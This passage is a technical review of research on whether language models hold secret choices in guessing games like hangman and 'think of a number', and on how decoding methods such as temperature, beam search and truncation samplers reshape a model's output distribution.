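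Shkolnikov tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models read ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly, and the experimenter's software filled in "DONE" as their reply. If the replies had varied, with "Done!" in one game and "Okay, I have one" in another, their wording could have contained information about a choice. When the models were then asked which option they had chosen, their answers ranged over all ten.

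In a second version, the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. In a third, sampling selected an option, which then became part of the conversation, and the models later preferred that option in about 99 per cent of branches. These models could keep to a secret reliably once the text contained one. They also gave reasons for their choice, which fitted whichever option sampling had produced.

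### Thinking of a number

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a shorter game. The researchers asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, inserted a scripted reply confirming that it had, and then asked whether the number was, for example, 4. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model holds one number in each trial and answers correctly, its probabilities of answering yes for the ten numbers must add up to 1.

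For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, because they said no to almost every guess. "No" is the more likely answer to any single guess, since each number has about a one in ten chance of being right, but a player who has chosen a number must say yes to one of the ten. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but when the researchers changed the range, its sum was 2.18 for three numbers and 0.08 for twenty.

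If the yes rates for the ten numbers add up to something far from 1, that is good evidence that the player had no number in mind. A sum of 1 isn't evidence that it did, because a player that decides only when asked would also score 1 if it said yes to each number 10 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.98 therefore doesn't show that it had a number in mind.

Huang and colleagues also asked two models up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 173 of 200. The researchers blame the lack of a stored object. A player with an object in mind only needs to compare it with an elephant, but a player without one has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones.

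Their control experiment weakens that explanation. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, the share of games it finished without a contradiction rose only from 13.5 to 21 per cent. Adding the correct rankings of all the objects brought it to 27.5 per cent. GPT-4o still failed most games with this information in front of it, so the missing object can't be the main cause of its contradictions.

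Their third task was a mind-reading trick. The model is asked to think of four numbers, then copy, move and discard them as instructed. If it does this correctly, the last number left always equals one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model named the same number for both in 26 per cent of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning, did so in all 150.

### Hangman with and without private notes

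In hangman, the host picks a secret word, shows a blank for each letter and fills in the letters the player guesses correctly. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model with access only to the visible conversation can't host the game properly.

Their proof starts at a point in the game where at least two words still fit. Suppose the board shows six blanks, the secret could be "planet" or "puzzle", and the player guesses Z. The right reply is no if the word is "planet" and yes if it is "puzzle". The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model has the same probability of saying yes in both. To always reply correctly, it would need that probability to be 0 for "planet" and 1 for "puzzle", which is impossible even if its replies are random.

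The proof assumes that the secret can differ between two games with the same conversation so far. A model that used "planet" in every game would always say no to Z and never be inconsistent, even though a player who didn't know this would still have to consider "puzzle". The argument therefore rules out a model that chooses its word afresh in each game, but not one that always uses the same word.

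To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues used a stricter version of the regeneration test. After four turns, they split the game into separate branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fitted the board, and one was the word the model had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed that word and denied the other four. They ran 50 games per condition.

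| What the model could consult besides the conversation | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The low scores in the first row don't by themselves mean that the models played badly. Suppose only the five candidate words are left and a perfect late player finds them equally likely. Asked about each word on a separate branch, it confirms the revealed word with probability 1/5 and denies each of the others with probability 4/5, so it passes with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8 per cent. The models without notes scored close to that.

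Their mistakes were different, though. The late player would most often fail by denying the revealed word and confirming another (47 per cent). GPT-OSS 20B typically denied every candidate, like the models that rejected all ten numbers, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words at once.

The existing memory systems didn't help because they store and retrieve what the conversation already contains, such as the letters guessed so far, whereas the successful notes contained the secret word itself. Qwen3 32B passed 92 per cent of the time when the software made it update its notes every turn, but only 12 per cent when it could choose when to rewrite them.

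The researchers repeated the test with a medical training exercise in which the model must keep an illness secret while a student asks about symptoms. Without notes, the models passed between 2 and 26 per cent of the time. With notes rewritten every turn, GPT-OSS 120B reached 96 per cent, but Qwen3 32B only 18 per cent. Qwen3 tended to reveal the illness in the open conversation, which counted as a failure.

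### Choices written in hidden reasoning

Many current models write private reasoning before each reply, and they can store a secret there. Shanahan and colleagues anticipated this in a footnote, noting that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, or in coded form in the visible dialogue.

A word chosen during reasoning lasts only as long as that reasoning stays in the model's input. Baldelli and colleagues tried hangman on Gemini 3 in November 2025, in an interface that displayed summaries of its reasoning. Gemini chose "GALAXY" and showed six blanks. When the player guessed A, the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. Gemini had lost its first word and picked another, but the visible game contains no contradiction because "JUNGLE" also has six letters.

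Baldelli and colleagues assumed that chat interfaces discard private reasoning between turns, which is no longer true everywhere. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex now keep private reasoning in the conversation history. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* describes a similar arrangement for recent Claude models, if the developer's software sends the earlier reasoning back with each request.

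If its reasoning is kept in the context, a model can be an early player. Once it has written "GALAXY" in its private reasoning, every later reply depends on that word, and regenerating the reveal should give "GALAXY" again. Regenerating the first reply would still produce a new choice, because generation would restart before the word was written.

Such a secret can still get lost. OpenAI's products replace very long conversations with a summary, so the word survives only if the summary includes it. If a developer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, which can't read the other model's reasoning, the software leaves that reasoning out until the conversation returns to the first model. Opus 5.5 could then be hosting a game of hangman without access to the word Fable 5.1 chose.

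Private reasoning also doesn't put the choice any earlier than the writing, because sampling selected "GALAXY" only as Gemini wrote it.

### When hidden states fix an unwritten word

Hidden states can carry a word that the model never writes. Researchers have trained models to play taboo, in which each model gives hints about one secret word without using it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared the hidden states of 21 such versions of Gemma-2-9B at the start of each reply with those of the original model, and looked for patterns that appeared only after the training. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these patterns had the secret word among its four closest vocabulary tokens, and in 12 the secret word was the closest.

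*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that in models of this kind, the secret word is present in the hidden states while the model reads the user's question, before it writes any hint. The word a model represents can also come from the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models were told to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and their hidden states represented that word as they wrote.

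Training put the secret in the taboo models' weights, so the secret is the same in every game. In the other experiment, the user supplied the word. In neither case did a model choose a word for one particular game, which would need something that differs between games.

An unwritten answer can also be fixed because the question determines it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*When Does a Language Model Commit?*, 2026) had Qwen3-4B work through small problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and give its verdict on the last line. At every token before that, they calculated how probable each of the two possible verdicts would be if the model had to answer immediately. They counted the answer as settled once the eventual verdict had at least 88 per cent of the two verdicts' combined probability and stayed ahead from then on. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict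 was visible, depending on the version of the task.

A linear probe could predict the balance between yes and no from a single hidden state. The correlation was at least 0.93 in the three versions for which Zhang and colleagues give figures. Steering shifted that balance but didn't reliably change the verdict, so the evidence that the model uses this preference is weaker than the evidence that it encodes it.

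"Think of a number" has no correct answer, so only the model's own tendencies can favour one number over another, and these can be strong. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o at temperature 1 confirmed the number 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, 6 in 20 per cent and 8 in 12.5 per cent. The researchers then lowered the temperature to 0.1, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The share for 7 rose to 89.5 per cent, so in about nine games out of ten GPT-4o behaved much as if it had chosen 7 in advance. It confirmed 6 in 8.5 per cent of trials and the other numbers almost never.

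If one object has nearly all the probability, repeated reveals will agree, and the model will pass the regeneration test without having picked anything in that game. For the player's purposes, the hidden states then fix the object, although anyone who knows which object the model favors can win with the first guess. When the probability is spread broadly, as over Shkolnikov's ten options, the hidden states leave the object open until the model writes it.

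The number a model favours can also change as it answers questions. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly select one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which number the model had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43 per cent of turns and DeepSeek-V3.1's in 38 per cent, and both models' answers changed at least once in every game. The temperature was 0, so the changes came from the added questions and answers rather than from random sampling.

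Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's belief about its target. Shkolnikov objects that there was no target to drift from, and that each side question measures only what the model favours after reading that question. When he repeated questions, he found similar changes in conversations that contained no choice and almost none in conversations that contained one. His reading fits the evidence better, because the text of these games never singled out one number.

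Training can make a favourite more stable. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B with a penalty for moving away from its first distribution over the ten numbers, and the share of turns in which its answer changed fell from 37 to 14 per cent. The answer still changed at least once in 95 per cent of games.

These guessing-game results come from the models' answers and output probabilities, so they show how widely the possible reveals are spread, but not whether the hidden states encode that spread. A probe trained on the hidden state just after "DONE" could test this. The model has not chosen a number at that point, but the probe might show that the hidden state encodes 7 as three times as likely as 6.

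## Five poems under greedy, beam, temperature and truncated decoding

When Huang and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's temperature in the number-guessing game, the model confirmed 7, already its most common choice, even more often. Each reply was a single word, yes or no, so sharpening the next-token distribution also sharpened the distribution over replies. In longer texts, a decoding method that favours probable tokens can make the most probable text less likely to be produced, as the five toy poems from the first section show.

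Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. By the chain rule, this reproduces the sequence distribution exactly, so "Moon over water" comes up 36 per cent of the time. The other common methods all change the distribution.

### Greedy choice and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It starts with "Rain", at 0.6 against 0.4, and then finds three second words tied at 1/3. If the software breaks ties by taking the first word on its list, it writes "Rain on the roof" every time. That poem has a probability of 0.20, while the most probable poem, "Moon over water", has 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it because the 0.6 for "Rain" is the combined probability of three poems, each at 0.20, and it can't go back after choosing the first word.

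Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both "Rain" (0.6) and "Moon" (0.4) after the first step. It then scores all five two-word openings and keeps "Moon over" (0.36) and one of the "Rain" openings (0.20). When both poems are complete, it returns the more probable one, which here is the mode.

That success depends on the beam keeping "Moon" at the first step. Suppose the first words were "Rain" and "Snow" at 0.35 each and "Moon" at 0.30, with three equally likely poems after each of the first two. The best poem would still start with "Moon", at 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 against about 0.12 for each of the others, but a beam of two would drop "Moon" at the first step. A beam of one is the same as greedy decoding, and a large enough beam always finds the mode, as *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) points out. With a real vocabulary, that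 beam can be far too large for any computer to hold.

### Temperature for tokens and for whole poems

Temperature sampling still picks each word at random but changes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the decoder squares each next-token probability and rescales the results to add up to one. For the first word, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.692 for "Rain" and 0.308 for "Moon". The three words after "Rain" stay at 1/3 each. After "Moon", 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012. "Moon over water" now has a probability of 0.308 × 0.988 = 0.304, and each "Rain" poem has 0.231.

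So a setting meant to favour probable text made the most probable poem less likely than under plain sampling, and made three of the less probable poems more likely.

Squaring the probabilities of whole poems gives a very different result. The squares are 0.04 for each "Rain" poem, 0.1296 for "Moon over water" and 0.0016 for "Moon under ice", which total 0.2512. Dividing by that total gives "Moon over water" a probability of 0.516. As the temperature approaches zero, token-level temperature becomes greedy decoding, which always starts with "Rain", while whole-poem temperature always returns the mode, "Moon over water".

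*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives temperature sampling as the exact solution to a trade-off between a high expected score and a second term that, for ordinary temperature, rewards spreading probability across more options. Token-level temperature solves this trade-off one token at a time, without accounting for how each choice affects the options available later, while sharpening whole completions solves it for the complete text.

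### A different constant for each text

The gap between 0.304 and 0.516 comes entirely from the rescaling. Let x be a complete text, and let Zᵢ be the sum of the powered probabilities of all possible tokens at step i, which is what the decoder divides by there. Multiplying the steps together gives

local: p(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Rescaling once over all whole completions gives

global: p(x)^(1/T) / Z

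The numerators are identical. The global Z is the same for every text, so it cancels when we take the ratio of two texts' probabilities. The local constants depend on the tokens before each step, so their product differs from text to text.

For the poems, the first step has Z₁ = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The second constant is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.333 after "Rain" and 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 after "Moon". Local normalisation therefore divides each "Rain" poem by 0.173 and each "Moon" poem by 0.426, which gives the "Rain" poems an advantage of nearly two and a half times. This happens because the model's probabilities are more spread out after "Rain". Squaring reduces the sum of three equal probabilities more than a sum dominated by one large probability, and local normalisation then rescales both sums to 1.

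To match the global result, the decoder would have to give "Rain" a probability of 0.478 as the first word. Each first word's weight is its squared probability times the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible continuations, which is 0.36 × 0.333 = 0.12 for "Rain" and 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.131 for "Moon". Normalizing gives "Rain" 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.131) = 0.478. At this point, however, the model outputs only the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. As the first section showed, these are sums over all the continuations, but they add up unsquared probabilities, and the sums of squares can't be recovered from them. Practical methods for sharpening whole texts have to estimate the missing sums, usually by generating ahead.

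A cleverer choice of temperatures can't fix this. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, proved it with a counterexample that has two first tokens, A and B, each with probability 0.5. The two texts that start with A have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that start with B have 0.25 each. At a global temperature of 0.5, A's share is

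(0.1² + 0.4²) / (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.17 / 0.295 = 0.576

But A and B start out equally likely, and raising two equal probabilities to the same power leaves them equal. Sampling with token-level temperature therefore starts with A half the time, even if the temperature changes at every step.

The five poems show the same thing. Any positive token-level temperature keeps "Rain" more likely than "Moon", because 0.6 is more than 0.4, whereas sharpening the distribution over whole poems makes "Moon" more likely. More generally, Zenn and Geiping note that no single token-level temperature reproduces the sharpened sequence distribution unless the local normalizing constants are the same for every prefix, which is rarely true of real language.

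### The unreliable tail

Plain sampling reproduces the model's distribution exactly, including its errors, which is one reason people use other decoding methods. Most tokens in the vocabulary are unsuitable at any step, and the model gives each of these a tiny probability. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, describes this tail of unlikely tokens as the region where a model's estimates are least reliable.

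A small chance of drawing an unsuitable token at each step adds up over a text. Suppose, to invent a figure, that unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 2 per cent at each step. The chance of drawing none of them in 100 tokens is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The model also has to continue from whatever it has written, so one bad token can ruin the rest of the text.

High temperature makes this much worse. Suppose one good token has a probability of 0.98 and 10,000 bad tokens split the other 0.02 equally. At a temperature of 1.3, the bad tokens' combined share rises to about 30 per cent, because raising probabilities to a power below one increases small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, and these increases add up over 10,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, their share falls below 0.01 per cent.

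In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues reported that, at the other extreme, the most probable texts in open-ended writing become extremely repetitive, a problem they called text degeneration. Zhang and colleagues print an example in which GPT-2, a 2019 model, was given a prompt about a company that had changed its phone menu to push callers towards email. A highly probable continuation soon repeated the prompt almost word for word. As a compromise, Holtzman's group proposed deleting the tail at each step and sampling from the rest. Methods of this kind are called truncation samplers. The next section is about whether the most probable texts are good ones.

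### Top-k, nucleus and min-p

Truncation samplers differ in which tokens they keep. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. Each method then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and samples the next token from them.

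Top-k keeps the same number of words at every position, which works badly at some of them. With k = 2, the decoder keeps both possible first words and both words after "Moon", but only two of the three words after "Rain". It therefore removes "Rain again", which has a probability of 0.20, while keeping "Moon under ice", which has a probability of 0.04.

Nucleus sampling can also remove good texts, even though it adapts to the shape of the distribution. At p = 0.55, "Rain" alone passes the threshold with 0.6, so the decoder removes "Moon", which begins the most probable poem. After "Rain", one word reaches only 0.33 and two reach 0.67, so the decoder also removes one of the "Rain" poems. The two remaining poems had a combined probability of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40. This is below 0.55 because the threshold applies at each step and the fractions kept multiply. The smallest set of whole poems that reaches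 0.55 would instead contain "Moon over water" and one "Rain" poem.

A threshold of 0.55 is unusually strict. At the common setting of 0.95, nucleus sampling keeps all five poems, and at 0.85 it deletes only "Moon under ice". Min-p at 0.2 also deletes only that poem, because after "Moon" it requires a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

| Method | Rain A | Rain B | Rain C | Moon A | Moon B |
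|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam of two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, each token | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.304 | 0.004 |
| Temperature 0.5, whole poems | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.516 | 0.006 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Same deletions, rescaled over whole poems | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
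| Nucleus, p = 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.85, or min-p at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

The top-k rows show that truncation has the same flaw as temperature. The local constant is now the total probability of the tokens the decoder keeps, which is 2/3 after "Rain" and 1 after "Moon". So the two surviving "Rain" poems go from 0.20 to 0.30, while "Moon over water" stays at 0.36. A single rescaling would have increased all the survivors by the same factor.

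People often combine truncation with temperature, and the order can matter. With a temperature of 0.5 and top-p truncation at p = 0.65, applying temperature first raises "Rain" from 0.6 to 0.692, which is above p, so truncation deletes "Moon". Truncating first keeps both words, because 0.6 is below p. Top-k gives the same result in either order, because temperature never changes the ranking.

### Undoing the distortion

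The natural remedy would be to truncate as usual but rescale only once, over whole texts. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues tried this in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024), using four small open models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They had to approximate the global version because nobody can add up the probabilities of all the texts that survive truncation. They generated texts with ordinary local decoding and went through them in runs of 500, accepting or rejecting each new text as a replacement for the current one in a way that cancels the rescaling at each token. They used the last accepted text in each run as their sample.

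They compared the results with human writing from the web using MAUVE, an automatic score that rises as two collections of text become more alike. Global normalisation scored lower in most settings, often much lower. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, nucleus sampling at 0.9 scored 0.57 with local normalisation and 0.08 with global, and top-k sampling at 100 scored 0.44 with local and 0.05 with global. The globally normalised texts were shorter and more repetitive, and they often contained stray symbols or bits of code.

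Gareev and colleagues offer several explanations, most of which involve the constants used in local rescaling. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one. Local rescaling partly compensates for this at each step, so removing it favours short texts. Removing it also favours loops, because the distortion it introduces happens to penalise repetition. When a model has started repeating itself, it gives one next token nearly all the probability, so truncation deletes almost nothing and local rescaling adds almost nothing. If a decoder keeps 90 per cent of the probability at each step of ordinary prose and 99.9 per cent in a loop, then over 100 tokens local rescaling multiplies the probability of the prose by about 38,000 and that of the loop by 1.1.

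The experiment used small base models from 2023, which loop easily, and chose each sample from only about 500 texts that local decoding had produced. Plain sampling without truncation also scored about as well as the best truncated settings, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer truncation. But human ratings support its result on global versus token-by-token sampling. When Zhang and colleagues had people judge texts from GPT-2, a sampler that applied temperature globally did poorly against the token-by-token methods, even though it discarded the most probable texts.

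*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) instead treats the distortion as a defect. Kempton and Burrell measure it for each text by the product of its local constants, and found it largest for top-k and smallest for nucleus sampling. This fits the definitions, since nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps at least 95 per cent of the probability at every step, so its constants stay between 0.95 and 1. Top-k may keep nearly all the probability at one step and a small fraction at the next. The distortion would cancel if every text had the same product, and Kempton and Burrell see the variation between texts as a major reason why top-k does worse than nucleus sampling.

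They also argue that the distortion worsens the trade-off between quality and diversity. The poems give a small example, using average surprisal as a rough measure of quality (lower is better) and entropy as a rough measure of diversity. A token-level temperature of 0.5 gives an entropy of 2.02 bits and an average surprisal of 2.07 bits under the original model. A whole-poem temperature of about 0.77 gives the same entropy but an average surprisal of 2.03 bits, which means the sampled poems are slightly more probable on average.

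Global normalisation necessarily does better in that comparison, because Zenn and Geiping show that sharpening the sequence distribution gives the best possible trade-off between average log probability and entropy. The dispute is therefore about whether probability is a good measure of quality. The distortion from local normalisation does harm when probable text is good text, but it can help when the most probable texts are loops, as they evidently were in the Pythia experiments. It also leaves a statistical trace, which *TempTest* uses to detect machine-written text even when the model that wrote it is unknown.

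### The dispute over min-p

Min-p shows how hard it is to establish that one truncation method is better than another. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed it to keep text coherent at high temperatures, and reported that it improved both quality and diversity. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its highest review scores in 2025 and selected it for a talk.

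*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) then re-examined the evidence for min-p. The human evaluation had collected scores for min-p, top-p and sampling with temperature alone, but the original paper left out the temperature-only scores, a third of the total. It had also pooled all its conditions into one statistical test. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared min-p with each of the other two methods separately in the high-diversity setting, on quality and on diversity, at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of these 12 comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

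They also ran tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation method. These tests and a rerun took about 6,000 A100 GPU-hours. A method with more settings has more chances of a lucky high score, so they compared the best results from equal numbers of settings, and min-p's advantage disappeared. With a different prompt format, min-p scored highest for 2 of 12 models. In the original paper's tests with a language model as judge, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain temperature sampling.

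In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) says the dispute began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all the methods were roughly the same, and that he could make any of them win by choosing which results to show.

The only comparison that remained significant after the correction was for quality at a temperature of 3, against sampling without truncation. Truncation ought to help at such a high temperature, and La Rosa's later experiments suggest that it helps almost nowhere else, at least for questions with a checkable answer. He tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. From 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they ran on to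 the token limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

At temperature 1.3, every truncation method he tried recovered accuracy in the fragile models. At 0.7 and 1.0, none clearly improved on temperature alone in the robust models, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. With only 50 questions per task, he could not rule out gains of up to 9 points. He did not test stories or other open-ended writing, which truncation was designed for. For that kind of writing, Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred nucleus sampling when quality mattered most, and that all the methods did about equally well when diversity mattered most.

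Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, explain why such comparisons are hard to settle. Nearly all truncation methods sort the tokens by probability and keep the top of the list, so at any step one method's set contains the other's. This lets two methods share their random draws. Software draws a token from the larger set, and if the smaller set also contains it, both methods write it. Otherwise the stricter method draws again and the texts diverge. If one decoder used plain sampling on the poems and the other used nucleus sampling at 0.85, their texts would diverge only when the draw was "Moon under", which would happen 4 per cent of the time.

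Real texts have many more places to diverge than these poems do. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95 had diverged in 73 per cent of pairs within 256 tokens and in about 94 per cent within 1,024. Yet accuracy barely changed, with no gap above 2.4 percentage points across eight pairs of methods and settings. The model reached the right answer nearly as often even though the distributions over sequences were very different.

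Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that researchers would normally need roughly 15,000 to 24,000 questions to detect a one-point difference with a single answer per question, far more than any of their four benchmarks contains. Sharing the random draws and taking several answers per question both reduce that number. They found that 8 answers per question would be enough on GSM8K, and about 210 on a set of 30 competition problems.

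### Decoding in current models

Most language models today sample at moderate temperatures. La Rosa found in July 2026 that the usual defaults lay between 0.6 and 1.0. The default was 1.0 in the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer interfaces, 0.6 in the configuration file for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. Mistral recommended 0.15 for some of its models. By default, llama.cpp's server also applies top-k at 40, nucleus sampling at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05, and it truncates before applying temperature.

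Temperature 1.0 with no truncation is plain sampling, so a developer who uses these settings should get texts in proportion to the model's own sequence distribution, provided the company changes nothing else. Mild truncation alters short answers only slightly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, compared 75 distributions of answers with and without nucleus sampling at 0.95. Truncation typically moved about 3.5 per cent of the probability from some numbers to others, and never more than 8.2 per cent. Shifts of that size add up over a long text, as the diverging pairs on GSM8K show.

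Developers are also losing control over these settings in some commercial models. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that developers using Claude Opus 4.1 could set either temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. Someone who samples these models many times can still estimate how often each answer appears, but can't vary the decoding to find out how much of that pattern comes from the model and how much from Anthropic's sampling.

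## The most probable text: empty translations and sharpened sampling

Greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures all favour probable text, on the assumption that probable text tends to be good. The hardest test of that assumption is the mode, the single most probable completion. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the exact mode for each of 2,169 sentences given to an English-to-German neural translation network. Such a network writes one token at a time, as a chatbot does, with the source sentence as its prompt. For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of an end-of-text token.

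They could guarantee finding the most probable translation because adding a token to a text always lowers its probability. They first ran a beam search to get one complete translation. Then they explored the alternatives branch by branch, abandoning each branch as soon as its probability fell below that of the most probable complete translation found so far.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the mode | Empty output |
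|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Beam search did well here partly because it so often failed to find the most probable translation. Larger beams found it more often but produced shorter and worse translations. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these models need just the right amount of search error, which they found highly unsatisfactory. Even in the best of the four models they tested, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

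### One short text against a thousand long ones

Suppose a sentence has 1,000 good translations of 20 tokens each, and the model's token probabilities within each translation have a geometric mean of 0.7. Each translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, and together they have about 0.8. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty string is the mode. Plain sampling would still produce a good translation about 800 times in 1,000 and the empty string about once.

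Longer sentences make this worse. At 40 tokens, each translation has a probability of 0.7⁴⁰, or about 0.0000006, so a one-in-a-million chance of stopping immediately is enough to make the empty string the mode. In the experiment, the mode was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

Banning the empty string doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were not much longer than that minimum. When they instead fixed the length to that of the human translation, on about half of the test set, the most probable translation of that length was usually fine, and exact search scored 37.9 compared with 37.0 for a beam of ten.

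Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that researchers were blaming translation models for problems caused by how researchers used them. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered between 16 and 58 per cent of the model's total probability on average, depending on the languages. On Sinhala and Nepali test sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1 per cent. When the empty string appeared at all, it appeared about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples.

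We can infer little about a distribution from a text this rare. The samples generally matched human translations in length and word choice better than beam search output did, so the models had learned much that their modes didn't reflect.

Individual samples were still worse on average than beam search output. Eikema and Aziz therefore tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 translations and picks the one most similar to the whole set. The method doesn't pick the empty string, because it resembles none of the others. It scored higher than beam search on the Sinhala and Nepali test sets (an average of 26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, another overlap score) but lower on German (34.4 against 37.1).

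*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is a poor summary but asks what causes bad modes. That seems the right question, because low probability alone doesn't make a mode bad. The most probable translation of the right length also had only a tiny share of the total probability, yet it was good.

Length can't be the whole explanation either. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate continuations of exactly 30 tokens and asked 146 people to rate 100 of them. Ratings rose with probability up to a log probability of about −58, then fell as probability increased further. They call this the likelihood trap. Texts more probable than that, many of them repetitive, made up less than 0.5 per cent of the model's samples.

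### Power sampling

Research on reasoning seems to suggest the opposite. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing whole texts with probability proportional to p(text)^α, usually with α = 4. At that setting, the method is the same as applying a temperature of 0.25 once to the distribution over whole texts. For the five poems in the previous section, this would raise the share of "Moon over water" from 0.36 to 0.78.

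Nobody can add up p(text)⁴ over every possible text, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only compares two texts at a time, so the unknown total cancels out.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a token-level temperature of 0.25.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm divides the new text's p(text)⁴ by the old text's. It then corrects this ratio for how readily the model proposes each version from the other.
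4. If the corrected ratio is at least 1, the new text replaces the old one. Otherwise it does so with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. After ten such proposals, the model adds another block. Later proposals can still go back and rewrite earlier blocks.

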